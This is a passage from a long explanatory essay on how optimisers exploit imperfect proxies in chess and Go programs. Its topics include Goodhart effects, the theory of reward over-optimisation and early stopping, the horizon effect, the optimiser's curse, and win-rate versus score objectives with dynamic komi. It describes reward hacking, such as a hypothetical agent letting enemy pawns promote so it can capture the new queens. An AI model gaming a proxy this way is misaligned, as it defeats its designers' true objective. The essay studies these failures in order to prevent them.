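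We can't tell from these two games how often the tactic succeeded. The second was a blitz game, and Rybka was also very short of time. But in both games the program gave up a safe draw because of a material lead it could not use, so the failure was more than a shallow search missing a trap. Garrabrant suggests keeping a proxy secret from adversaries. That is hard in chess, where an opponent can study a program's games, and Zappa's operator needed only a general idea of how Rybka evaluated material.

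The Rybka games also show how much the variants overlap. The reply to Garrabrant's post includes the complaint that "adversarial" is a very broad category. Manheim answered that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. Rybka's evaluation would have been wrong about a fortress against any opponent, and Zappa's operator exploited that extremal error to win.

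Manheim and Garrabrant also count the agent that receives the reward as a kind of adversary. They call this the *cobra effect*, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras. A chess agent that earned nine points for every captured queen might similarly let the opponent's pawns promote to queens, then capture the new queens.

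### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Over-optimisation can occur during training without anyone setting a trap. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an abstract example in which the goal and the proxy are positively correlated, but only points inside a circle are possible. Someone who draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy will usually get a good value of the goal too. With enough draws, the chosen point approaches the place on the circle's edge where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is back at zero, because the boundary now determines the choice and the correlation no longer matters.

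Karwowski and colleagues found a boundary of this kind in reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If η(s, a) is the frequency of action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for it, then the expected return is

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. We can treat the list of frequencies as a point in space. The return then rises at a constant rate in some direction, which depends on the reward function. The true reward has one such direction and the proxy has another, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

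An agent can only act in states it can reach, so only some lists of frequencies are possible. These lists fill a region with flat sides, and its corners correspond to policies with no random choices. Training on the proxy moves the agent through this region, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

A simplified example with two variables shows what happens at the sides. Let y be the material a chess agent captures per game, and let x be how exposed it leaves its king, from −4 to 4, where 0 is the usual level. Suppose the agent can capture at most 4 + x/4 points, so it must expose its king more than usual to capture more than 4. The proxy is y and the true objective is 2y − x. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0.

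| Stage of training | King exposure x | Proxy y | True objective 2y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reaches the limit on captures | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Agent has moved along the limit as far as it can | 4 | 5 | 6 |

At first the agent can gain material without changing how exposed its king is, and the true objective rises. Once it has captured all the material it can this way, it can capture more only by exposing its king. Capturing the last point of material adds four units of exposure, and the true objective falls from 8 to 6.

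A boundary can make the true reward fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, these angles are about 27° and 14°. If captures mattered more, and the true reward were 8y − x, the first angle would be only 7°, and the true reward would keep rising along the boundary.

In most environments, the path meets one boundary after another. It changes direction at each one and then gains less of the proxy for the same amount of change in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for an agent that always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. The last gains in the proxy therefore require the largest changes in behaviour, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

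### How often the fall happened

The experiments used four kinds of environment:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, which the agent crosses to reach a corner
- smaller grids with a cliff along one edge, where an agent next to the drop had a 50% chance of slipping
- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them
- branching trees, in which some branches end the run and others lead back to the root

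Karwowski and colleagues calculated policies with a standard algorithm instead of training neural networks. They made each policy's choices more or less random to control how strongly it optimised the proxy. Two ways of doing this gave similar results.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, a figure based on 30,400 data points and including falls of any size. Small falls were much more common than large ones. Falls tended to be larger and start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward, and were slightly smaller for agents that discounted later rewards heavily. These links were weak or moderate, with a correlation of about 0.29 between the proxy's distance from the true reward and the size of the fall. The number of states made no significant difference.

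### Stopping early, and what it costs

The same geometry suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward, but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can safely continue as long as the proxy rises fast enough for the distance the policy moves. The agent should stop when

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy reward)

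where the length is the steepest rate at which the proxy can rise. In the chess example this is 1. With θ at 27°, the right-hand side is about 0.45. Before the limit on captures, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance, and along the limit it gains only 0.24. The rule therefore stops the agent at the limit, where the true objective is 8.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The table shows the percentage of true reward lost through early stopping for one of the two ways of controlling optimisation.

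| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids, with random penalties | 29% | 21% |
| Grids, with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The loss is large because the rule protects against every true reward within the angle θ. In the chess example, the true objective could also have been 2y + x, for an agent that plays better when it takes risks with its king. The angle would be the same, so the agent would still stop at 8, although continuing along the limit would have taken it to 14. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

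The guarantee also depends on a correct value of θ. If the chess agent's designer believed that the angle was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.17, so the gain of 0.24 along the limit would pass and the true objective would fall to 6.

### From small environments to large games

The geometric argument applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, so in principle it covers chess against an opponent with a fixed policy. It doesn't cover self-play, where the opponent changes along with the agent, which changes the region of possible behaviour during training. A neural network also learns from samples of play and may follow the steepest path only loosely.

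The 19.3% figure carries over much less well, partly because the rewards were random and partly because the environments were small. The number of states made no difference in the range tested, which is some reason to expect falls in larger games, but chess is far outside that range. The environments with random transitions had at most 512 states, while a chess game can be in any of more than 5,000 positions after White's second move.

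The stopping rule is even harder to apply, because it requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each state. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from sample runs, but warn that this may take a lot of resources and be inaccurate.

Designers of game-playing programs have an easier option because they can measure the true objective directly. They can save copies of the agent during training, have the copies play test matches, and keep the one that wins most. This needs no estimate of θ, and it doesn't stop a run that is still improving. But it can only choose among the policies that training has produced. In the chess example, it would select the agent that scores 8 on the true objective. The best possible agent scores 10 by capturing only 3 points per game and keeping its king as safe as it can, but training on captures never produces that agent.

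## How search picks out errors in the evaluation of positions

A chess program can over-optimise material without any training, because search also selects for a high score. The program compares thousands or millions of positions and plays towards the one with the best evaluation. If the evaluation is badly wrong about a few of them, the search is quite likely to find one.

### Minimax on a material count

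Suppose a program playing White looks three plies ahead: its own move, Black's reply and its own next move. Material is level, and the program scores each final position as White's material total minus Black's. It is choosing between a quiet move and taking a pawn with a knight.

| White's move | Black's reply | White's next move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Quiet move | Quiet move | 0 |
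| Quiet move | Leaves a pawn undefended | Takes the pawn | +1 |
| Knight takes pawn | Pawn takes knight | Queen takes rook | +3 |
| Knight takes pawn | Pawn takes knight | Quiet move | −2 |
| Knight takes pawn | Quiet move | Knight takes undefended bishop | +4 |
| Knight takes pawn | Quiet move | Knight retreats | +1 |

The program works backwards from White's last move, giving each of Black's replies the highest score that White can reach from it. Black's two replies to the quiet move score 0 and +1, and the two replies to the knight's capture score +3 and +4. Black picks the lower score in each pair, so the quiet move scores 0, the capture scores +3, and White takes the pawn.

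But the +3 comes from the middle of an exchange. White has lost a knight for a pawn, and its queen has just taken a rook that Black was defending. Black's next move, one ply beyond the search, takes the queen and leaves White at −6. With −6 in that row instead of +3, White's best score after losing the knight is −2, so the quiet first move is better.

The program won't take the rook. After Black captures the knight, the program searches again from the new position and finds the recapture, but it has already lost the knight.

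Baxter and colleagues point out that a minimax score is the evaluation of a single position, the one reached when both sides make their best-scoring moves. The score includes no other evaluations that could average out an error in that one. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that for a game-playing program "reality exists in terms of the output of the static evaluation function".

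### Quiescence search

Shannon had already restricted his formula to quiet positions, and *quiescence search* is a way of reaching them. When the regular search reaches its depth limit, the program keeps searching, but usually only captures. At each step, the side to move can make a capture or accept the current score.

In the example, Black can accept a score of +3 or take the queen, which makes the score −6. The search therefore scores the position as −6, so the program plays the quiet first move instead. Searching the captures takes relatively little time because most positions have far fewer captures than legal moves.

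A side can also be about to lose a piece that no capture wins yet. A search that follows only captures then stops before the loss, and the program can even steer towards such a position.

### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this problem the *horizon effect*. His best-known example involves a program that searches three plies and then follows captures. White's bishop on a4 is under attack from a pawn. It can retreat to b3, but another pawn then advances to c4 and traps it. The program finds this loss and looks for something better:

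1. It advances a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so the search expects Black to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, and the three plies are used up. The pawn's advance to c4 isn't a capture, so the quiescence search misses it. The program expects to lose one point instead of three.
2. Black takes the pawn, and the next search finds the threat again. The program now gives up a rook for a bishop, which costs two more points. It plans to retreat its own bishop to b3 afterwards, and once again the search stops there.

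Black still wins the bishop in the end, and White has given up three extra points to delay the loss. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a large lead into a hopeless position.

Friedel's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (2020), a translation of his 1983 magazine article, gives an example in which the program gives up only pawns to delay the loss of a rook. Black could win easily by letting White's bishop take the rook. Many programs of the time instead put four pawns, one after another, between the bishop and the rook. The bishop took all four, and the game was then a draw.

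Friedel also found that he could provoke the error. In another lost position, he could have captured a trapped knight on the first move, but he moved his king away instead. His opponent, a popular chess computer called the CC Sensory 9, would have won if it had ignored the knight, but it gave up two pawns to "save" it and let him draw.

Berliner also described a *positive* horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain because a larger one lies beyond its search. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion. If White advances it at once, Black must give up a knight for it, and a three-ply search finds this gain. White could secure a new queen by first making two bishop moves, which Black can't stop. Both methods gain material, but the quick one leaves White with the difficult task of giving checkmate with a bishop and a knight.

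Programmers tried to search important lines more deeply. The MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt had his program look two plies further whenever it found a new best line. The extra plies expose a threat that takes one move to carry out, but Berliner objected that the program would still miss threats that take two or more. Many later programs search checks more deeply. In a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect.

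Berliner was too pessimistic about the consequences of the horizon effect. Chess programs had gained almost no strength between 1968 and 1973, and he took this as a sign that their basic design was near its limits. He wanted programs with more chess knowledge and much narrower searches. Deep Blue later beat the world champion with a deep search on fast hardware. Its search still had a horizon, but so many moves ahead that human opponents could rarely exploit it.

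### The optimiser's curse

The program that chose among 20 moves by an inexact score overestimated the move it picked. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this tends to happen whenever someone picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, even if every estimate is right on average. In their illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option picked is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

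The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their original figures for this effect after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern stayed the same. In chess, this means errors matter most when several moves are about equally good.

In minimax search, the opponent also chooses. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and all nine final positions are truly worth 0, with errors as above. Black picks the lowest of three scores, so each of White's moves gets −0.85 on average. White then picks the highest of these, which averages about −0.22. The two biases partly cancel, leaving the final score slightly too low on average. Errors alone still determine White's choice, because White plays the move whose lowest-scored reply happened to score highest.

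Beal and Smith's random evaluations, which led a program towards positions with many legal moves, depended on the same bias. There it was useful.

If the errors are equally large for every move, as they were for those 20 moves, the move with the highest score is still the best choice. The curse is more harmful when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth $10, with errors of about $2, and five are each worth −$20, with errors of about $100. Someone who picks the highest of the ten estimates will choose one of the −$20 actions about 90% of the time.

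Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to pull the noisy ones further. If true values average 0 with variance s², and an estimate M has an error with variance e², then the corrected value is

M × s² / (s² + e²)

If s² is 1, a quiet move that scores +1 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 0.8 after the correction. A capture in a complicated position that scores +2 with an error variance of 3 is worth 0.5, so the quiet move is better. Quiescence search also addresses this problem, but by reducing the error itself in the positions where it tends to be largest.

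The correction requires good variance estimates. According to Arbital, a very wide search will also find the options for which those estimates are wrong.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions. Each final position in these games is a win or a loss, independently of its neighbours. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises this work.

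To see how this can happen, suppose every position offers two moves and the evaluation misjudges 10% of positions, at random and equally often at every depth. Suppose also that 61.8% of positions are wins for the player to move. This share stays the same from one ply to the next, because a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, and 0.618² is about 0.382, the share of lost positions. The table shows how often a one-ply search misjudges each kind of position.

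| Position of the player to move | Share of positions | Misjudged after one ply |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, since both moves lose | 38.2% | 19% |
| Won by one of the two moves | 47.2% | 9% |
| Won by either move | 14.6% | 1% |

The search misjudges lost positions most often, because it takes the better of two scores and a mistake about either move makes the position look won. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 11.7% after one ply, 14.1% after two and 16.0% after three. Searching deeper therefore gives the program worse information about which move to play.

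This depends on the strong assumptions that the true values of neighbouring positions are independent, that the errors are also independent, and that the evaluation gets no better as the game goes on.

### Why depth helps in real chess

Chess positions that are one move apart usually resemble each other. If White is a queen up, White is probably still winning after most sensible moves. Nau studied games with this property in 1983, as did Scheucher and Kaindl in 1998. They gave each move a number and valued a final position by adding up the numbers along the path to it, so final positions that shared most of their path had similar values. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, this similarity between sibling positions was enough to make the effect disappear.

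If the two moves in each position of the calculation above always had the same true value, a two-ply search would misjudge only 2.0% of lost positions and 3.6% of won ones, even with an evaluation as inaccurate as before. A mistake about a won position would survive only if the search misjudged both branches. This case is extreme, because it doesn't matter which of two equally good moves the program plays, and chess lies between it and the case above.

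Nau, with Bratko and others, returned to the question in 2010 and found that deeper search was most likely to do harm in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. They found no widespread harm in real games, although it occurred in certain parts of chess and in some versions of Kalah, a game in which players move seeds between pits.

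Chess also breaks the assumption that the evaluation is equally bad everywhere, since material predicts the result better late in the game than early on. Results from actual play also suggest that deeper search helps. KnightCap, which learned its weights from online games, easily beat versions of the program Crafty that searched no deeper than it did. But Baxter and colleagues report that faster programs with deeper searches routinely crushed it. They doubted that a better evaluation could fix this, because the evaluation would have to predict tactics without looking ahead.

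### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages the results below a move instead of taking the highest or lowest. This should make it less sensitive to a single bad evaluation, but averaging also has a weakness.

Nguyen and Ramanujan studied UCT, the most widely used version. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c√(log n / m)

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the position, and m is the number of visits to the move. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. With a large c, the search spreads its visits almost evenly.

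In one family of artificial games, every position is a win or a loss. A player in a won position always has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a probability called the *critical rate*. At a critical rate of 0, no move from a won position loses, and at 1, every move except one does.

Consider a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, where one move from the starting position wins and the other loses. Immediately after the winning move, 100% of positions are wins for the first player, compared with 0% after the losing move. One ply later the figures are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with every ply. If a search spreads its visits evenly and averages the results, the two moves therefore become harder to tell apart as its tree grows, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

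Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at a critical rate of 1 when c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For 100 positions that means a c of about 330, far above ordinary settings, which are around 1. So the theorem alone is no cause for concern. However, the effect also appeared at much lower values in their experiments. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and let UCT search between 10 and 100,000 positions:

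- At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse whatever the other settings.
- At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and with high values of c.
- At 0.5, it almost never happened.

Ordinary minimax search had the same problem in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. UCT showed few signs of it on the artificial games from the 1980s.

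In large samples of real chess positions analysed with Stockfish, between 40% and 50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. The analysis ignored draws and counted even the slightest advantage as a win, so a "losing" move may only have turned a drawn position that slightly favoured White into one that slightly favoured Black.

Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications, and advise anyone using UCT to plot its performance against search time before relying on it. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero direct most of their visits to moves that a network suggests, so their search is much less even than the one in the theorem.

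### Stockfish's evaluation in 2026

Today's strongest programs still search to a limited depth and score the positions they reach. They improve on earlier programs mainly by scoring those positions more accurately. Stockfish removed its last hand-written evaluation terms in version 16.1 and now evaluates positions entirely with a neural network, which is small enough to score a position in less than a microsecond.

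Stockfish's network learns from game results indirectly. According to the release notes for version 19, it trains on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's networks learn from games the program plays against itself. At first they predicted the expected score, but since July 2019, as Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains, they have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Stockfish's network therefore imitates one that has learned how games tend to end. If games with a fortress usually end in draws, training can lower the scores of such positions.

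How informative results are depends on the quality of the games. Leela's training deliberately introduces blunders into its games, which made the predicted chances less realistic, and Lc0 (2023) mentions corrections for this.

Stockfish 18 added inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat, information that a material count lacks in the middle of an exchange. Its search also adjusts evaluations based on patterns it has found. Stockfish's developers say that refinements to the search make this version significantly better at evaluating fortresses, but their announcement gives no figures. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates the release of version 19 to 5 September 2026. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and dropped a second, smaller network that had performed poorly in some positions. It gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in test matches.

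Stockfish still displays its scores in pawns, but the unit no longer refers to material. Stockfish's FAQ explains that a score of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A *win-draw-loss model* makes the conversion. For an internal score v, the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

where a is the score at which the program wins half its games and b determines how steep the curve is. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records the latest fit, based on 109 million positions from about 2 million games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish. With typical material on the board, it gives these chances:

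| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | less than 0.1% |
| +1.0 | 50% | 50% | less than 0.1% |
| +2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.1% |

An advantage of +1.0 corresponds to an expected score of 75%, compared with 64% for an extra pawn on Hair's curve. The unit also changes between versions. After the September fit, Stockfish showed roughly +1.00 for a position it had shown as +0.78, although neither the position nor the program's play had changed. The model affects only the displayed numbers, so it makes the evaluation easier to interpret but doesn't correct errors in the search.

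The search can also cause errors itself. Stockfish reaches great depths by discarding most moves early. According to its FAQ, version 15.1 examined on average only about 1.5 moves per position at a depth of 50 plies, and the program therefore misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find. Its developers accept this because they judge changes by the results of test games, typically tens of thousands of them, and the extra depth gains more wins than discarding moves loses.

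## Territory in Go: maximising the margin or the chance of winning

Stockfish's displayed scores now refer to the chance of winning instead of material. Go programs changed similarly in 2006, when they began to count wins instead of points. The case for this change is less obvious in Go than in chess, because the winner in Go is decided by points.

### Area scoring and komi

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and remove any enemy stones they completely surround. Under *area scoring*, each player gets one point at the end for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called *komi*, typically 7.5. The half point prevents draws.

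Bouzy's *MCTS for Computer Go* gives an example on a 9×9 board in which Black finishes with 44 points and White with 37. Komi raises White's total to 44.5, so White wins by half a point.

The player with more points at the end of a Go game, once komi is included, always wins, whereas a chess player can win with fewer pieces. But the size of the margin doesn't matter in Go, where a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty.

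If a program could calculate every line of play to the end, it could safely maximise the margin, because the move with the highest guaranteed margin would win whenever a winning move existed. Maximising the margin can conflict with maximising the chance of winning only when the program is uncertain about the result.

Suppose a program is choosing between a safe move, which wins by 1 point with probability 0.95, and an ambitious move, which wins by 30 points with probability 0.80. If either move fails, the program loses by 10. (These margins ignore the half point.) The average margins are:

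- safe move: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45
- ambitious move: 0.80 × 30 − 0.20 × 10 = 22

A program that maximises its average margin plays the ambitious move and loses four times as often as it would with the safe one. It would still choose the ambitious move even if that move won only 27% of the time.

### From average scores to average wins

Monte Carlo programs estimate these averages from simulated games called *playouts*. Each playout ends with a count, so the program can record either the margin or only the winner.

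The first Monte Carlo Go program, Bernd Brügmann's Gobble of 1993, used the score. Cazenave's *Playing the Right Atari* explains that Gobble rated each move by the average score of the playouts in which it was the first move played on its intersection, at any stage of the playout. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone also began by averaging scores. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reports a test of this version on 9×9 boards against GNU Go, a conventional program. Crazy Stone won 25% of 100 games with 4 minutes per game, and 36% with 16.

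Coulom also measured how misleading a high average score can be early in a search. He rated positions by the average score of their best-looking move, then compared these ratings with his best estimates from searches twice as long. After 128 playouts, the ratings were too high by an average of 37 points on an 81-point board. Many moves had received only a few playouts by then, so the best-looking move was often just the luckiest, which is another example of the optimiser's curse. After 262,144 playouts, the average error was a quarter of a point.

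A win rate can also be too high by luck, but a few freak playouts affect it much less. Suppose a program runs 100 playouts after each of two moves:

| Move | Playouts | Average margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid move | 60 wins by 5 points, 40 losses by 5 | +1.00 | 60% |
| Doubtful attack | 45 wins by 5 points, 5 wins by 60, 50 losses by 5 | +2.75 | 50% |

In the five big wins, the simulated opponent let a large group of stones die. A competent opponent would save the group, but those five playouts are enough to give the attack the higher average margin.

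According to Cazenave, Crazy Stone was using the percentage of playouts won by the 2006 Computer Olympiad, where it won the 9×9 tournament. MoGo, which soon overtook it, scored each playout 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly briefly explained that they preferred this to the territory score because it was "much more robust".

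It is hard to say how much strength the change added. Cazenave wrote his own version of Crazy Stone that counted wins, and it won 52% of 100 games against the same version of GNU Go. But he had also switched to UCT for choosing which moves to explore, and he allowed 100,000 playouts per move. With 32 seconds of processor time per move, his program won 41% of 200 games. Coulom's program had roughly that much time when it won 36%, assuming each side makes about 30 moves. But the computers were different, and with so few games, chance could easily explain a gap of five percentage points.

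The report on the *Eighteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, an online event, takes it as established that maximising the chance of winning works better than maximising the margin. The leading programs have adopted win counting, which supports this, but we can't determine the size of the gain from the results against GNU Go.

### Why AlphaGo gave up points

Counting wins gave the programs an odd style, which Coulom (2007) summed up in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* as "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". A program that is ahead has no reason to keep more points than it needs, and one that is behind can risk losing more points because a loss by fifty is no worse than a loss by one.

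Observers noticed the same pattern in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo chose its moves by their estimated chance of winning, which can lose points in two ways.

A program that maximises its chance of winning may give up points for safety. Suppose AlphaGo leads by 10.5 points and has a 98.5% chance of winning if it keeps the whole lead. If simplifying the position would give up 7 points but raise that chance to 99%, AlphaGo will simplify. Human players do this too, although usually for a more visible gain in safety.

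When a Go program maximises its chance of winning, several moves may all seem certain to win. Its objective then does not favour the move that keeps the most points, so small errors in its estimates decide the choice. The program may give up 3 points for nothing if it still expects to win.

It is hard to tell from a program's moves alone whether it has made a mistake or is indifferent to the margin. In a Go forum thread, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, macelee (2016) wrote after about 30 games against programs that the programs gave up points easily when they were leading. Another player in the thread recalled AlphaGo making obvious endgame "mistakes" when it was ahead, where the lost points didn't affect the result. This comment is from memory and not from an analysis of the games, but we would expect a program with AlphaGo's objective, maximising the chance of winning,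 to play this way.

Giving up points is harmless only if the program has correctly evaluated the game as won. A program that leads by 10 points can misjudge a corner and still win, but the same mistake can lose the game if the lead is only half a point. The KGS tournament report describes programs that gave points away once they evaluated the game as won, which let their opponents catch up until the game was very close.

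### Handicap games

The weakness is most serious in handicap games, which let players of different strength compete on roughly equal terms. The weaker player takes Black and places up to nine stones on the board before White's first move, and komi is usually only 0.5. When the handicap is large, Black wins nearly all of a program's playouts at the start of the game, whichever colour the program is playing.

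Baudiš's thesis on his Go program Pachi, *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), attributes the poor play in such positions to a low signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that playout margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, that one move is 5 points better than another, and that the program runs 1,000 playouts for each.

| Position with the worse move | Win rate, worse move | Win rate, better move | Chance of picking the worse move |
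|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 60% | almost none |
| 50 points ahead | 99.4% | 99.7% | about 1 in 7 |

The better move gains 5 points in both positions, but in the second it wins only about three more playouts in a thousand, which is about the size of the random error in the comparison. Baudiš values a handicap stone at about 14 points, so three or four stones can create a lead of this size.

A program that is far behind has a worse problem, because hardly any playouts win and those that do often depend on the simulated opponent's mistakes. The search therefore favours the moves that the playouts misjudge most. According to Baudiš, these tend to be moves that a human can easily refute, rather than the clever traps that would be ideal. By contrast, strong human players who give a handicap usually play patiently and wait for mistakes.

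### Dynamic komi

Go players had long suggested a remedy called *dynamic komi*, in which the program changes the komi it uses to score its own playouts so that the game looks closer than it is. The real score stays the same. In the model, a program that is 50 points ahead can give its opponent 50 extra points of komi in the playouts. The two moves then win 50% and 60% of playouts again, and the program can easily tell which is better. Baudiš reports that programmers were sceptical because the adjustment deliberately makes the results in the search tree inaccurate.

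His simplest version applies only to handicap games. On move t, a program that has received n handicap stones charges itself

K = h × n × (1 − t/M)

points of extra komi, and from move M onwards it charges nothing. Values of about 7 for h and 200 for M worked best. With six stones, the extra komi starts at 42 points, falls to 21 by move 100, and disappears by move 200. Seven points is only half of what Baudiš thought a handicap stone was worth, but the exact value of h made little difference between 4 and 14.

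He also tried two versions that respond to the position and so work in any game. One adjusts the komi by the average score of recent playouts. The other raises the komi by a point when the program wins more than 50% of recent playouts, and lowers it by a point when the program wins less than 45%. If the win rate falls below 45% while extra komi counts against the program, the extra komi must stay below that amount for the rest of the game.

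Baudiš tested both versions in even games against an unmodified copy of Pachi:

| Komi adjusted by | Time per game | Win rate against unmodified Pachi |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.6 minutes | 46% ± 2% |
| Win rate | 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4% |
| Win rate | 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2% |
| Win rate | 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2% |
| Win rate | 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4% |

The best result, 59.4%, corresponds to about 65 Elo points. Against GNU Go, the version based on win rate scored 29% and unmodified Pachi scored 27.3%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so part of the gain may be specific to games against a near copy of the program.

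Dynamic komi still counts wins, but it changes what counts as a win, which can bring back the mistake that counting wins was meant to prevent. Suppose the program with the safe and ambitious moves adds 5 points of komi against itself. The safe move's 1-point wins now count as losses, so its win rate drops from 95% to 0, while the ambitious move's stays at 80%, and the program plays the ambitious move. This is a reason to cap the extra komi or phase it out before the end of the game, when a small lead may be all the program needs.

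Neural networks made dynamic komi harder to use. A program can rescore a finished playout with any komi, but a network trained only on games with a komi of 7.5 predicts the winner only for that komi. The network in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) instead predicts the result for many values of komi at once. Without dynamic komi, its program won 80.8% of even games against a baseline opponent, but its win rate in handicap games fell from 74% to 10.8% as the handicap grew. Adjusting the komi by the estimated score improved its handicap results, although a similar method had weakened Pachi in even games.

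*SAI* (2019) describes a program for 9×9 Go designed to play with handicaps and aim for high scores. Playing White against networks of similar strength, it could win a fair share of games after giving up as many as 6 points. Playing Black, it won less than 2% of games after giving up 4 points.

### KataGo's score utility

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, uses the margin directly. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, adds a small reward for points to the reward for winning, and the search maximises the sum:

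U = w + c × f((x − x₀)/b)

Here w is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The function f(z) = (2/π) arctan z is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero and levels off at −1 and +1. The weight c was 0.5 early in training and 0.4 later.

Because f never reaches 1, a weight of 0.4 limits the score's contribution to less than 0.4 in either direction, so every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, whatever the margin. A plain average of margins has no such limit, so extreme margins in five playouts could outweigh the other 95.

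Subtracting x₀ has a similar effect to dynamic komi. Suppose KataGo predicts a 60-point win on a 19×19 board and finds a way to gain 5 more points. With x₀ at 60, the extra points add about 0.066 to U. If x₀ were always 0, they would add only about 0.006, because the curve is almost flat that far from the centre. KataGo would then have little more incentive to keep its points than a program that maximises only its chance of winning.

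The score term can still make KataGo choose a move that is less likely to win. One percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02, so those 5 points of margin are worth a little over 3 percentage points of winning chance. In the two-move example, if the network predicts a margin of about 0, the safe move is worth 0.91 and the ambitious move 0.78, so KataGo would play the safe one. The safe move wins 95% of the time, but KataGo would switch to the ambitious move if that won at least 86% of the time. A program that maximises the average margin would switch at 27%.

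Wu's experiments don't show whether the score utility makes KataGo stronger or weaker overall. He retrained KataGo for about two days at a time with various components removed, but he never removed the score utility. He did remove two related training tasks, in which the network predicts the final score and the final owner of each intersection. Without them, KataGo's rating was 190 Elo points lower after the same amount of computation.

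That finding supports training the program to predict territory rather than rewarding it for gaining territory. Predicting territory helps with credit assignment. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the record of who owned each intersection identifies that corner, but the loss alone doesn't. Predicting ownership more accurately also gives the program no incentive to sacrifice a win for the corner.

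A reward for the margin is most useful when the candidate moves have almost the same chance of winning, as in handicap games or the endgame once the game is won. The reward then encourages the program to keep its points, which also protects it if it has overestimated its chances. In closer positions, the reward has to be small enough that a few large wins can't make up for a risky move's extra losses. KataGo caps and weights the reward, which limits how much winning chance it will trade for points, but only a weight of zero would rule out the trade.

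## When rewards for captures change the best strategy, and when they do not

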